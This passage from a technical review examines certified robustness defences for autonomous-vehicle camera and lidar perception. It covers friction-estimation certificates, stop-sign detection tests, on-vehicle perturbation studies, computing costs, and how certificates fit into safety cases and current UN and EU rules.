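*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extends a perception certificate to the control of a car's speed and steering. The system uses the camera to estimate how slippery the road is. A network classifies the weather or road surface, and a table converts the class into a range for cornering stiffness, the sideways force a tyre produces per unit of slip angle. The range is 80,000 to 120,000 newtons per radian for sunny weather, 40,000 to 60,000 for heavy rain and 20,000 to 40,000 for snow.

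The controller searches for the highest speed, with matching steering settings, at which it can keep the car close to the lane centre for every stiffness in this range. A less certain estimate gives a wider range and usually a lower speed. The search always has a solution because the car can stop.

Many wrong labels are harmless here. Mistaking sunny weather for snow makes the car slow down, but mistaking snow for sunny weather could make it skid. The team therefore gives each label a set of safe alternatives. The set for heavy rain contains heavy rain and snow, and the set for snow contains only snow. The certificate has to rule out only the labels outside the set, and its radius is

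(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(u)),

where p is the vote share of the winning label and u is the share of the most common unsafe one. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the votes are 60% for heavy rain, 38% for snow and 2% for light rain. An ordinary certificate has to keep heavy rain ahead of snow, which gives a radius of 0.07. The safety certificate only has to keep it ahead of light rain, and its radius is 0.29.

The controller's proof assumes that the range contains the true stiffness, which this certificate does not guarantee. For example, if the weather is sunny and the label is snow, the range is 20 to 40 while the true value is at least 80. Driving as if on snow is probably still safe, but the theorem does not cover this case.

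A second version predicts the stiffness directly and uses median smoothing to bound it. The paper states that this version remains stable under perturbations of any size, though larger ones reduce speed. The proof assumes a known limit on the network's ordinary error and computes the range from the unaltered image. A car under attack has only the altered image, so it would have to add the margins for ordinary error and the attack instead of using the larger one.

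The team tested both versions on images from CARLA and two sets of real photographs, using a mathematical model of the vehicle. Their instability score is zero when the car stays near the lane centre.

| Images | Undefended classifier under attack | Smoothed classifier under attack (best noise level) | Smoothed stiffness prediction under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 200 | 6.36 | 0 |
| RTK (road surfaces) | 37.5 | 18.99 | 0 |
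| RobotCar (city driving) | 61.5 | 6.82 | 0 |

The reductions are large, but the classifier results are measurements, not guarantees. The paper gives the attack size as 255 without a unit. If that means a total of 255 grey levels, it equals 1.0 on the scale used for certified radii, which is larger than the 0.61 radius for CARLA at the best noise level. The stiffness version had no instability, but it drove at a speed of about 16, compared with 28 to 29 for the undefended classifier without an attack (the paper gives no unit for speed either). The unsmoothed stiffness predictor also drove at 16 to 17 without an attack, so smoothing was not the main reason for the lower speed.

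Later research bounds where the vehicle can go as well as how its controller behaves. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, link each state of a system to the images its camera could record, and compute an outer limit on the states the system can reach. They tested this on standard control problems rather than road traffic. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a safety filter that uses a similar analysis to allow for uncertainty about the vehicle's state when its perception is under attack.

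### Altered stop signs in simulated fog and glare

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked whether a car would recognise a stop sign early enough to stop. Their February 2026 study, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, computes the stopping distance in metres as

s × r/3.6 + s²/(250 × f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of about a second and a dry road, the result is about 25.6 metres. The study requires the average confidence of five detectors to reach 0.75 by that point and stay there.

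The team ran 972 CARLA scenes with varied weather and partly hidden signs, then 1,056 more with harsher weather and altered signs. The table shows some of the cases the paper presents in detail.

| Scene | Confidence at the stopping distance | Distance at which confidence recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign, clear weather | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun glare | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
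| Ordinary sign partly hidden by an ambulance, clear weather | about 0 | 13.5 m |

Fog made the altered sign much harder to recognise at the stopping distance, but glare made no difference. This may be because the glare setting places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, an angle that the study elsewhere treats as night. Even without an attacker, the parked ambulance did as much damage as fog and an altered sign combined. In clear weather, confidence in the altered sign rose from 0.15 at about 32 metres to 0.70 at 23 metres, then fell to 0.42 at 17 metres. A car that reacted to each frame might start braking and then stop braking.

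These cases are examples of failure selected for the paper, so they do not show how often failures occur. The dry-road distance is also too short for the rain scenes, because the same car would need about 51 metres to stop on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

The simulated car kept a constant speed, so the study measured recognition but not driving. The study also included a check on a real vehicle, with a human driving and a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 25 mph, confidence was zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and passed 0.75 at about 13 metres. By the study's formula, braking takes 8.6 metres, so a car that recognised the sign at 13 metres could stop in time only if it reacted within 0.4 seconds. The study cites average reaction times of 0.8 to 0.9 seconds for automated cars.

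### Seventy-two perturbations on a Volkswagen Passat

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, July 2026) reports closed-loop tests on a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat. The researchers intercepted the car's live sensor data, altered it, and passed it on to the driving software. The car drove at 20 km/h along a public street without lane markings, with three curves and parked cars partly blocking its lane. The driving software was either a network that turns each camera image directly into a steering command or a lidar system with separate stages for detection, planning and control.

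The team first applied all 72 perturbations to a recorded drive and measured how much the outputs changed. They then checked which ones ran fast enough for live use. Five camera perturbations, including those for fog and rain, took more than 33 milliseconds per image, so the study has no on-vehicle results for a camera in simulated fog. The team tested the remaining perturbations in 119 runs on the car, starting at the highest severity and lowering it after a failure.

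According to the results table, 15 of 36 camera perturbations and 16 of 20 lidar perturbations caused at least one failed run. The camera system's failures included wild steering at the start, turning too much or too little in curves, and collisions. Most lidar failures were collisions. The offline errors below are the largest average squared changes in steering-wheel angle at any severity, in radians squared.

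| Camera perturbation | Offline error | Run on the car at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 5.78 | Wild steering at the start |
| Sun glare | 2.27 | Too little steering in a curve, about halfway |
| Raindrops | 1.88 | Completed |
| Histogram equalisation (stretched contrast) | 1.30 | Completed, with jerky steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.73 | Too much steering in a curve |
| Pixelation | 0.39 | Too much steering, after 72% of the route |
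| High-pass filter (keeps only fine detail) | 0.10 | Collision, after 96% of the route |

Across all camera perturbations, offline error correlated moderately (0.56) with the failure rate on the car. But none of the five worst combinations of perturbation and severity offline were among the five worst on the road. For lidar, lost detections correlated more weakly with failures (0.40). An offline test can therefore give a rough idea of which perturbations are dangerous, but it misses some of the worst.

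Most combinations were tested on the car only once, so chance could explain some results, such as the collision near the end of the route. The study used one car on one street, and the camera network had learned to drive on that street.

### How a small steering error becomes a large one

An average squared error leaves out the direction and timing of the errors. The high-pass filter's average squared error of 0.10 corresponds to a typical error of about 18 degrees at the steering wheel. The car wobbles slightly if the error alternates between left and right. If it always points the same way and nothing corrects it, a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase and a 15-to-1 steering ratio moves about 1 metre sideways in three seconds at 20 km/h, which could be enough to hit a parked car.

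In a recorded drive, the next image always comes from the correct position, however wrong the last steering command was. On the road, a steering error moves the car off that position, which changes its view of the street. The network may have seen few such views in training, so its next error may be larger.

Averages also hide brief errors. A change in white balance caused an offline error of at most 0.03, but at one point turned the steering wheel by about a sixth of a full turn. In runs that did not fail, the system kept at least 94% of its lidar detections of vehicles within 5 metres, but parked cars sometimes disappeared for a few frames. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this kept the planner from settling on a path.

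The team retrained the camera network on perturbed images, then drove the original and retrained versions three times each in normal conditions and three times each with four real disturbances: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops. The retrained network completed all 15 runs. The original completed all three in normal conditions but only one of the other 12. The improvement agrees with the RoboBEV results for real darkness and rain, although it was much larger on the car.

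In the same runs, the original network completed the course with simulated raindrops at the highest severity but failed all three times with real raindrops on the windscreen. The test with real raindrops used a longer route, which may explain part of the difference.

### Wrong outputs and unsafe driving

Some perception errors never affect the driving. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined three attacks that hide objects from detectors. Its evaluation included tracking, planning and control, and judged the attacks by outcomes such as collisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the finding that attacks which hide an object more than 70% of the time can still have no effect on a complete driving system. At 20 km/h and 30 frames a second, a car moves only 19 centimetres between frames,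 so a tracker can easily compensate for one wrong label. The tests on commercial cars also support this, since most of those cars stored the signs they had seen.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) describes closed-loop attacks on two driving models that explain their decisions in words. The attacks generally made driving less stable, but when a model was already heading for an accident, a perturbation sometimes prevented the accident or replaced it with another kind. A lower count of one type of incident is therefore weak evidence that a system is robust. *AD²* (2026) uses a broader score that combines traffic violations with the share of the route completed, and also covers attacks that are active only part of the time.

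A car can also drive unsafely when every certificate is valid. FocalsConv is certified to detect a vehicle ahead at every angle, but a planner that relied on its bounding boxes could still steer into that vehicle. The certified steering network described earlier has a certified average error of 8.05 degrees. If that is the angle of the steering wheel, a constant error that large would move the car in the example above almost 3 metres sideways in three seconds at 50 km/h, which is nearly the width of a lane.

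*CertVLA* (August 2026) handles this difference explicitly for robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. Its first certificate guarantees that at every decision the robot's action stays within a set tolerance of the one predicted with the adversarial patch removed, even if the patch moves between decisions. A second result guarantees that the robot completes its task, but only if the task meets a further condition. Such a condition would be much harder to establish for a car in traffic, because other drivers react to what the car does.

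## What a certificate adds to a vehicle safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as showing that any remaining risk is below an "unreasonable" level. Engineers split a broad claim about the vehicle into narrower ones, each needing its own test, analysis or proof. A certificate can support some of these claims.

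### The argument for one stop sign

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its car will stop at a stop sign even if someone has put a small sticker on the sign. The claim depends on every row of this table.

| Narrower claim | Possible evidence | Does a patch certificate for the classifier help? |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on real signs stay within the certified size and number | Records of vandalism and attacks | No |
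| The detector finds the sign and crops it properly | Detection tests | No |
| The classifier labels the clean sign correctly | Tests on labelled signs | Partly, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers |
| No allowed sticker changes the label | Patch certificate | Yes |
| The car runs the certified network, and the certification software has no bugs | Software controls, independent checks | No |
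| The car brakes in time once it has the label | Closed-loop and road tests | No |

Attack testing cannot replace the certificate in the fourth row, but the first row limits the certificate's value. The mask-trained sign classifier described earlier had a certified accuracy of 60%. If 70% (an invented figure) of the stickers on real signs fitted its threat model, and these appeared equally often on easy and difficult signs, the certificate would guarantee the right label in 42% of cases. The car might read many of the other signs correctly, but the manufacturer would need other evidence to show that.

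### Current standards and law

None of the main standards and rules requires a certified defence. In these documents, "certificate" usually means an official approval document. For example, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the certificate that authorities issue when they approve a type of fully automated vehicle.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Camera perception | Deliberate attacks |
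|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 | Hazards without any fault, such as a missed object in glare | Excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification, published in 2024 | Errors of AI components, including those caused by training data | No set robustness test |
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | In force since 2021 | No specific requirement | Risk assessment, proportionate countermeasures and tests of them |
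| New UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026, with national steps still to come | Detection of relevant objects and events | Consistent with Regulation 155 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, last consolidated in March 2026 | Missed and false detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight | Outside its definition of "operational safety" |
| EU AI Act | In force, but mostly not directly applicable to cars | Accuracy and robustness | Measures against adversarial examples where appropriate |

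ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The goal is to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown. A certificate can help because it covers, for example, every brightness shift within a given range, including values that nobody tested.

The new UN rules consist of a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, whose approvals other countries recognise. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements and mandated no specific technology. A manufacturer may therefore include a certificate in its safety case but does not have to.

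Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier date, reporting that the rules would enter into force in about a month. In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and the documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs include safety cases among the possible chapters. The public can comment until July 2027.

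The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), postponing the rules for high-risk AI in many regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). That date does not apply to cars, which belong to a separate group of products known as Section B. Only certain provisions of the Act apply directly to this group (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*). However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so the provision on adversarial examples, which calls for protective measures but not a proof, could still apply to cars through those rules.

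A sticker on a sign is hard to place in this division of work. It is a deliberate attack, which ISO 21448 excludes, but it does not touch the car's electronics. The example threats in UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity mostly concern servers, communication links, software updates and data inside the vehicle. The new rules don't obviously close this gap, since AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle security company, describes them as consistent with Regulation 155. Yan and Yin discuss adversarial examples in relation to the safety of the intended functionality. This makes technical sense, because glare and stickers can cause errors through the same weakness in a network. A manufacturer has to assign the problem to either its safety team or its security team.

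### 240,000 network runs a second

Consider a car with eight cameras that each record 30 frames a second. If it uses randomized smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies of every frame, it needs

8 × 30 × 1,000 = 240,000

network runs a second. The 2018 graphics card in the ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues managed about 900 runs a second, so the car would need around 260 of them. Newer processors are much faster, but driving cameras also produce much larger images.

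At the usual confidence level of 99.9%, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, so the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 108 per camera per hour, or 864 for all eight cameras. A wrong certificate overstates the radius, but the label may still be correct, and the error matters only if someone alters that frame. If the car draws fresh noise for every frame, the chance that any given three consecutive certificates are all wrong is at most one in a billion.

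A stricter error limit costs surprisingly little. To expect no more than one wrong certificate in 1,000 hours across all eight cameras, the car needs an allowance of about one in 864 million per frame. When all n copies get the same label, the lower confidence bound on the vote share is

α^(1/n),

where α is the error allowance. With the smaller α, about 2,980 copies give the same bound as 1,000 did before. Three times the computation therefore reduces the expected number of wrong certificates by a factor of 864,000. This calculation assumes one certified answer per frame, and a frame with twenty objects would have to share the allowance among them.

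Computing time is the harder limit. In *Certified Robustness in Automated Driving Perception*, a review of certified defences for images and lidar data, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend work on smoothing with fewer samples. One way to use fewer samples is to fix the radius in advance. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.25 requires a vote share of about 84%. After a small batch of noisy copies is used to choose the class, 40 more that all receive that class are enough to show this share with 99.9% confidence.

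| Method | Network runs per frame | Runs per second for eight cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with 100,000 copies | 100,000 | 24,000,000 |
| Smoothing with 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 240,000 |
| SegCertify | 110 | 26,400 |
| Smoothing with a fixed radius of 0.25 and a unanimous vote | 40, plus the first batch | 9,600, plus the first batches |
| Network with a known Lipschitz constant | 1 | 240 |

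The 40-copy figure applies only to easy frames. When the vote is closer, the car could add copies until the result is clear, but the statistics would have to account for the repeated checking. Even the Lipschitz networks of Massena and colleagues are too slow at present. They took about 0.1 seconds per image, so 240 images a second would occupy 24 data-centre processors. Other methods replace most of the sampling with a second network's predictions or an approximate formula, but their guarantees then depend on how accurate the predictions or formula are.

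### Certification before deployment and while driving

Engineers can avoid the time limit by certifying a labelled test set before the car goes on sale. The resulting certified accuracy is evidence about the design, because it estimates how often the guarantee would hold for similar images. It does not prove anything about an individual frame the camera captures on the road.

The size of the test set limits what engineers can conclude. If they certify the network's predictions as correct on all 3,000 independent test images, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. But the best segmentation certificates for city streets still fail on 14% to 18% of pixels, so failures are common even in a small test. The result also applies only to the trained network that was tested. Engineers have to repeat the certification after each update, because even retraining the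 same design from a different random start can change the result.

Some defences take less computation to run than to certify. PatchCleanser classifies 36 masked copies of an image if the predicted labels all agree, but needs 666 to certify a labelled image. A car could run the defence on every frame, and engineers could do the certification in the laboratory.

A certificate computed while driving applies to the current frame and shows only that the output is stable. The car could treat a missing certificate as a warning and slow down or rely more on another sensor. But SegCertify left 10% of pixels without a certificate in ordinary street scenes, so the planner would have to ignore most such warnings or drive very cautiously. An attacker could also trigger these warnings.

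### Valid certificates for wrong answers

A certificate does not cover changes outside its threat model, such as a larger sticker or a pattern of projected light, and it cannot correct a prediction that was already wrong. Engineers can find wrong predictions using a labelled test set, but there are no labels to check against while the car is driving.

False certificates are harder to guard against. The 2020 attack by Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein altered images with smooth shading far beyond the certified limit, and the resulting wrong labels received valid certificates. In their example, a car that accepted only frames with a certified radius of at least 0.2 would have rejected the original photograph and accepted the altered one, so a stricter threshold can make the problem worse.

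A safety case that relies on certificates computed while the car is driving therefore needs separate evidence that the received frame is close to the original. If the threat is tampering inside the car, cryptographic authentication of the camera data could provide this evidence. No similar check exists for light and shade in the street. However, Ghiasi and colleagues made their changes digitally, so it is uncertain whether an attacker could reproduce them on a real sign.

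### The dispute over practical value

In their VehicleSec survey of patch defences, Xiang and colleagues expect certified robustness to become "a future standard for the design and manufacturing of AI-powered vehicles". They argue that unexpected failures are intolerable in a car, and that a new attack may break any defence that lacks a proof. The long record of broken defences supports the second point. Their prediction has not yet come true, since the UN rules adopted three years later prescribe no technical method.

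Yin and colleagues consider randomized smoothing and certificates for systems that combine several sensors the most promising approaches. In their assessment, smoothing balances certified accuracy against computation and scales to large datasets while reducing clean accuracy by at most 12%. They also suggest that certified sensor fusion may withstand attacks on several sensors at once, with a certified accuracy above 60%.

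These figures are plausible only in some settings. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier that did best at a radius of 1.0 had a clean accuracy of 57%, about 17 points lower than a comparable undefended network. In the COMMIT experiments on camera and lidar, certified detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the fusion system and the change in the scene. Designers therefore can't assume that adding a sensor will raise certified accuracy above 60%.

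Critics have long objected that norm limits describe unrealistic attackers, an argument made in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018). Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over instead of adding a faint pixel pattern. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since storms and accidents also remove them.

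This objection is strong against the ℓ2 certificates for street images, whose radius is smaller than the effect of brightening the frame by one grey level. It is weaker against certificates for patches, brightness and camera rotation, which researchers developed partly in response to such concerns. It also doesn't cover appearing attacks, such as a poster that cars misread as a speed limit, because knocking over a real sign can't make cars see one where there was none. Current certificates for object detectors don't cover these attacks either, so appearing attacks are a stronger argument for further research than for existing methods.

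Other critics want researchers to evaluate the whole vehicle. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri review 237 papers and argue that static benchmarks rarely show how attacks affect a complete system. Of the 115 papers they class as defence research, 82 come from general computer vision and 33 from work on autonomous systems. They judge defences by speed, resource use, interpretability and adaptability to new threats. By these criteria, smoothing is too slow, and a certificate for a fixed threat model does not adapt.

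One alternative is redundancy, in which another sensor, a stored map or a tracker compensates for a camera error. This works well if the failures are independent. If the camera and the radar each miss one obstacle in 100, they would then both miss only one in 10,000. But if the radar misses half of the obstacles that the camera misses, both miss one in 200. The camera-radar systems tested by Zhou and colleagues relied heavily on their cameras, so the second sensor did not provide an independent check. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that fusion can even amplify an attack's effect. Radar also cannot read a speed limit, so the realistic backup for signs is a map, which may be out of date.

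Redundancy and certificates could also work together. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a car might use depth information when it cannot certify the result from its camera images. They leave open whether several robust components would make a whole vehicle easier to certify or whether the added complexity would make it harder.

Regulators currently put more effort into monitoring and management. In October 2026, the European Commission presented indicators for tracking the safety of automated vehicles in service, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to the summary published by GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monitoring can reveal attacks missing from the threat model, but only after events have occurred, and an attack on a single junction might produce only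 a few among millions of kilometres of ordinary driving. A certificate is available before the first attack, but it covers only specified changes.

The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system for vehicle manufacturers, with rules for data, model development, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal would regulate AI through organisational processes rather than technical requirements, and would avoid both product-specific AI tests and fresh approval of model updates. This would suit companies that update their networks often. But a manufacturer could replace a certified network with an uncertified one without new approval, unless its own procedures required it to repeat the proof.

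Japan has asked the UN group on automated driving to consider rules for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Such a system may not produce a separate sign label or object box to certify, so a certificate would have to bound the driving command instead. The certified steering network described earlier does this for camera rotations of up to 2 degrees.
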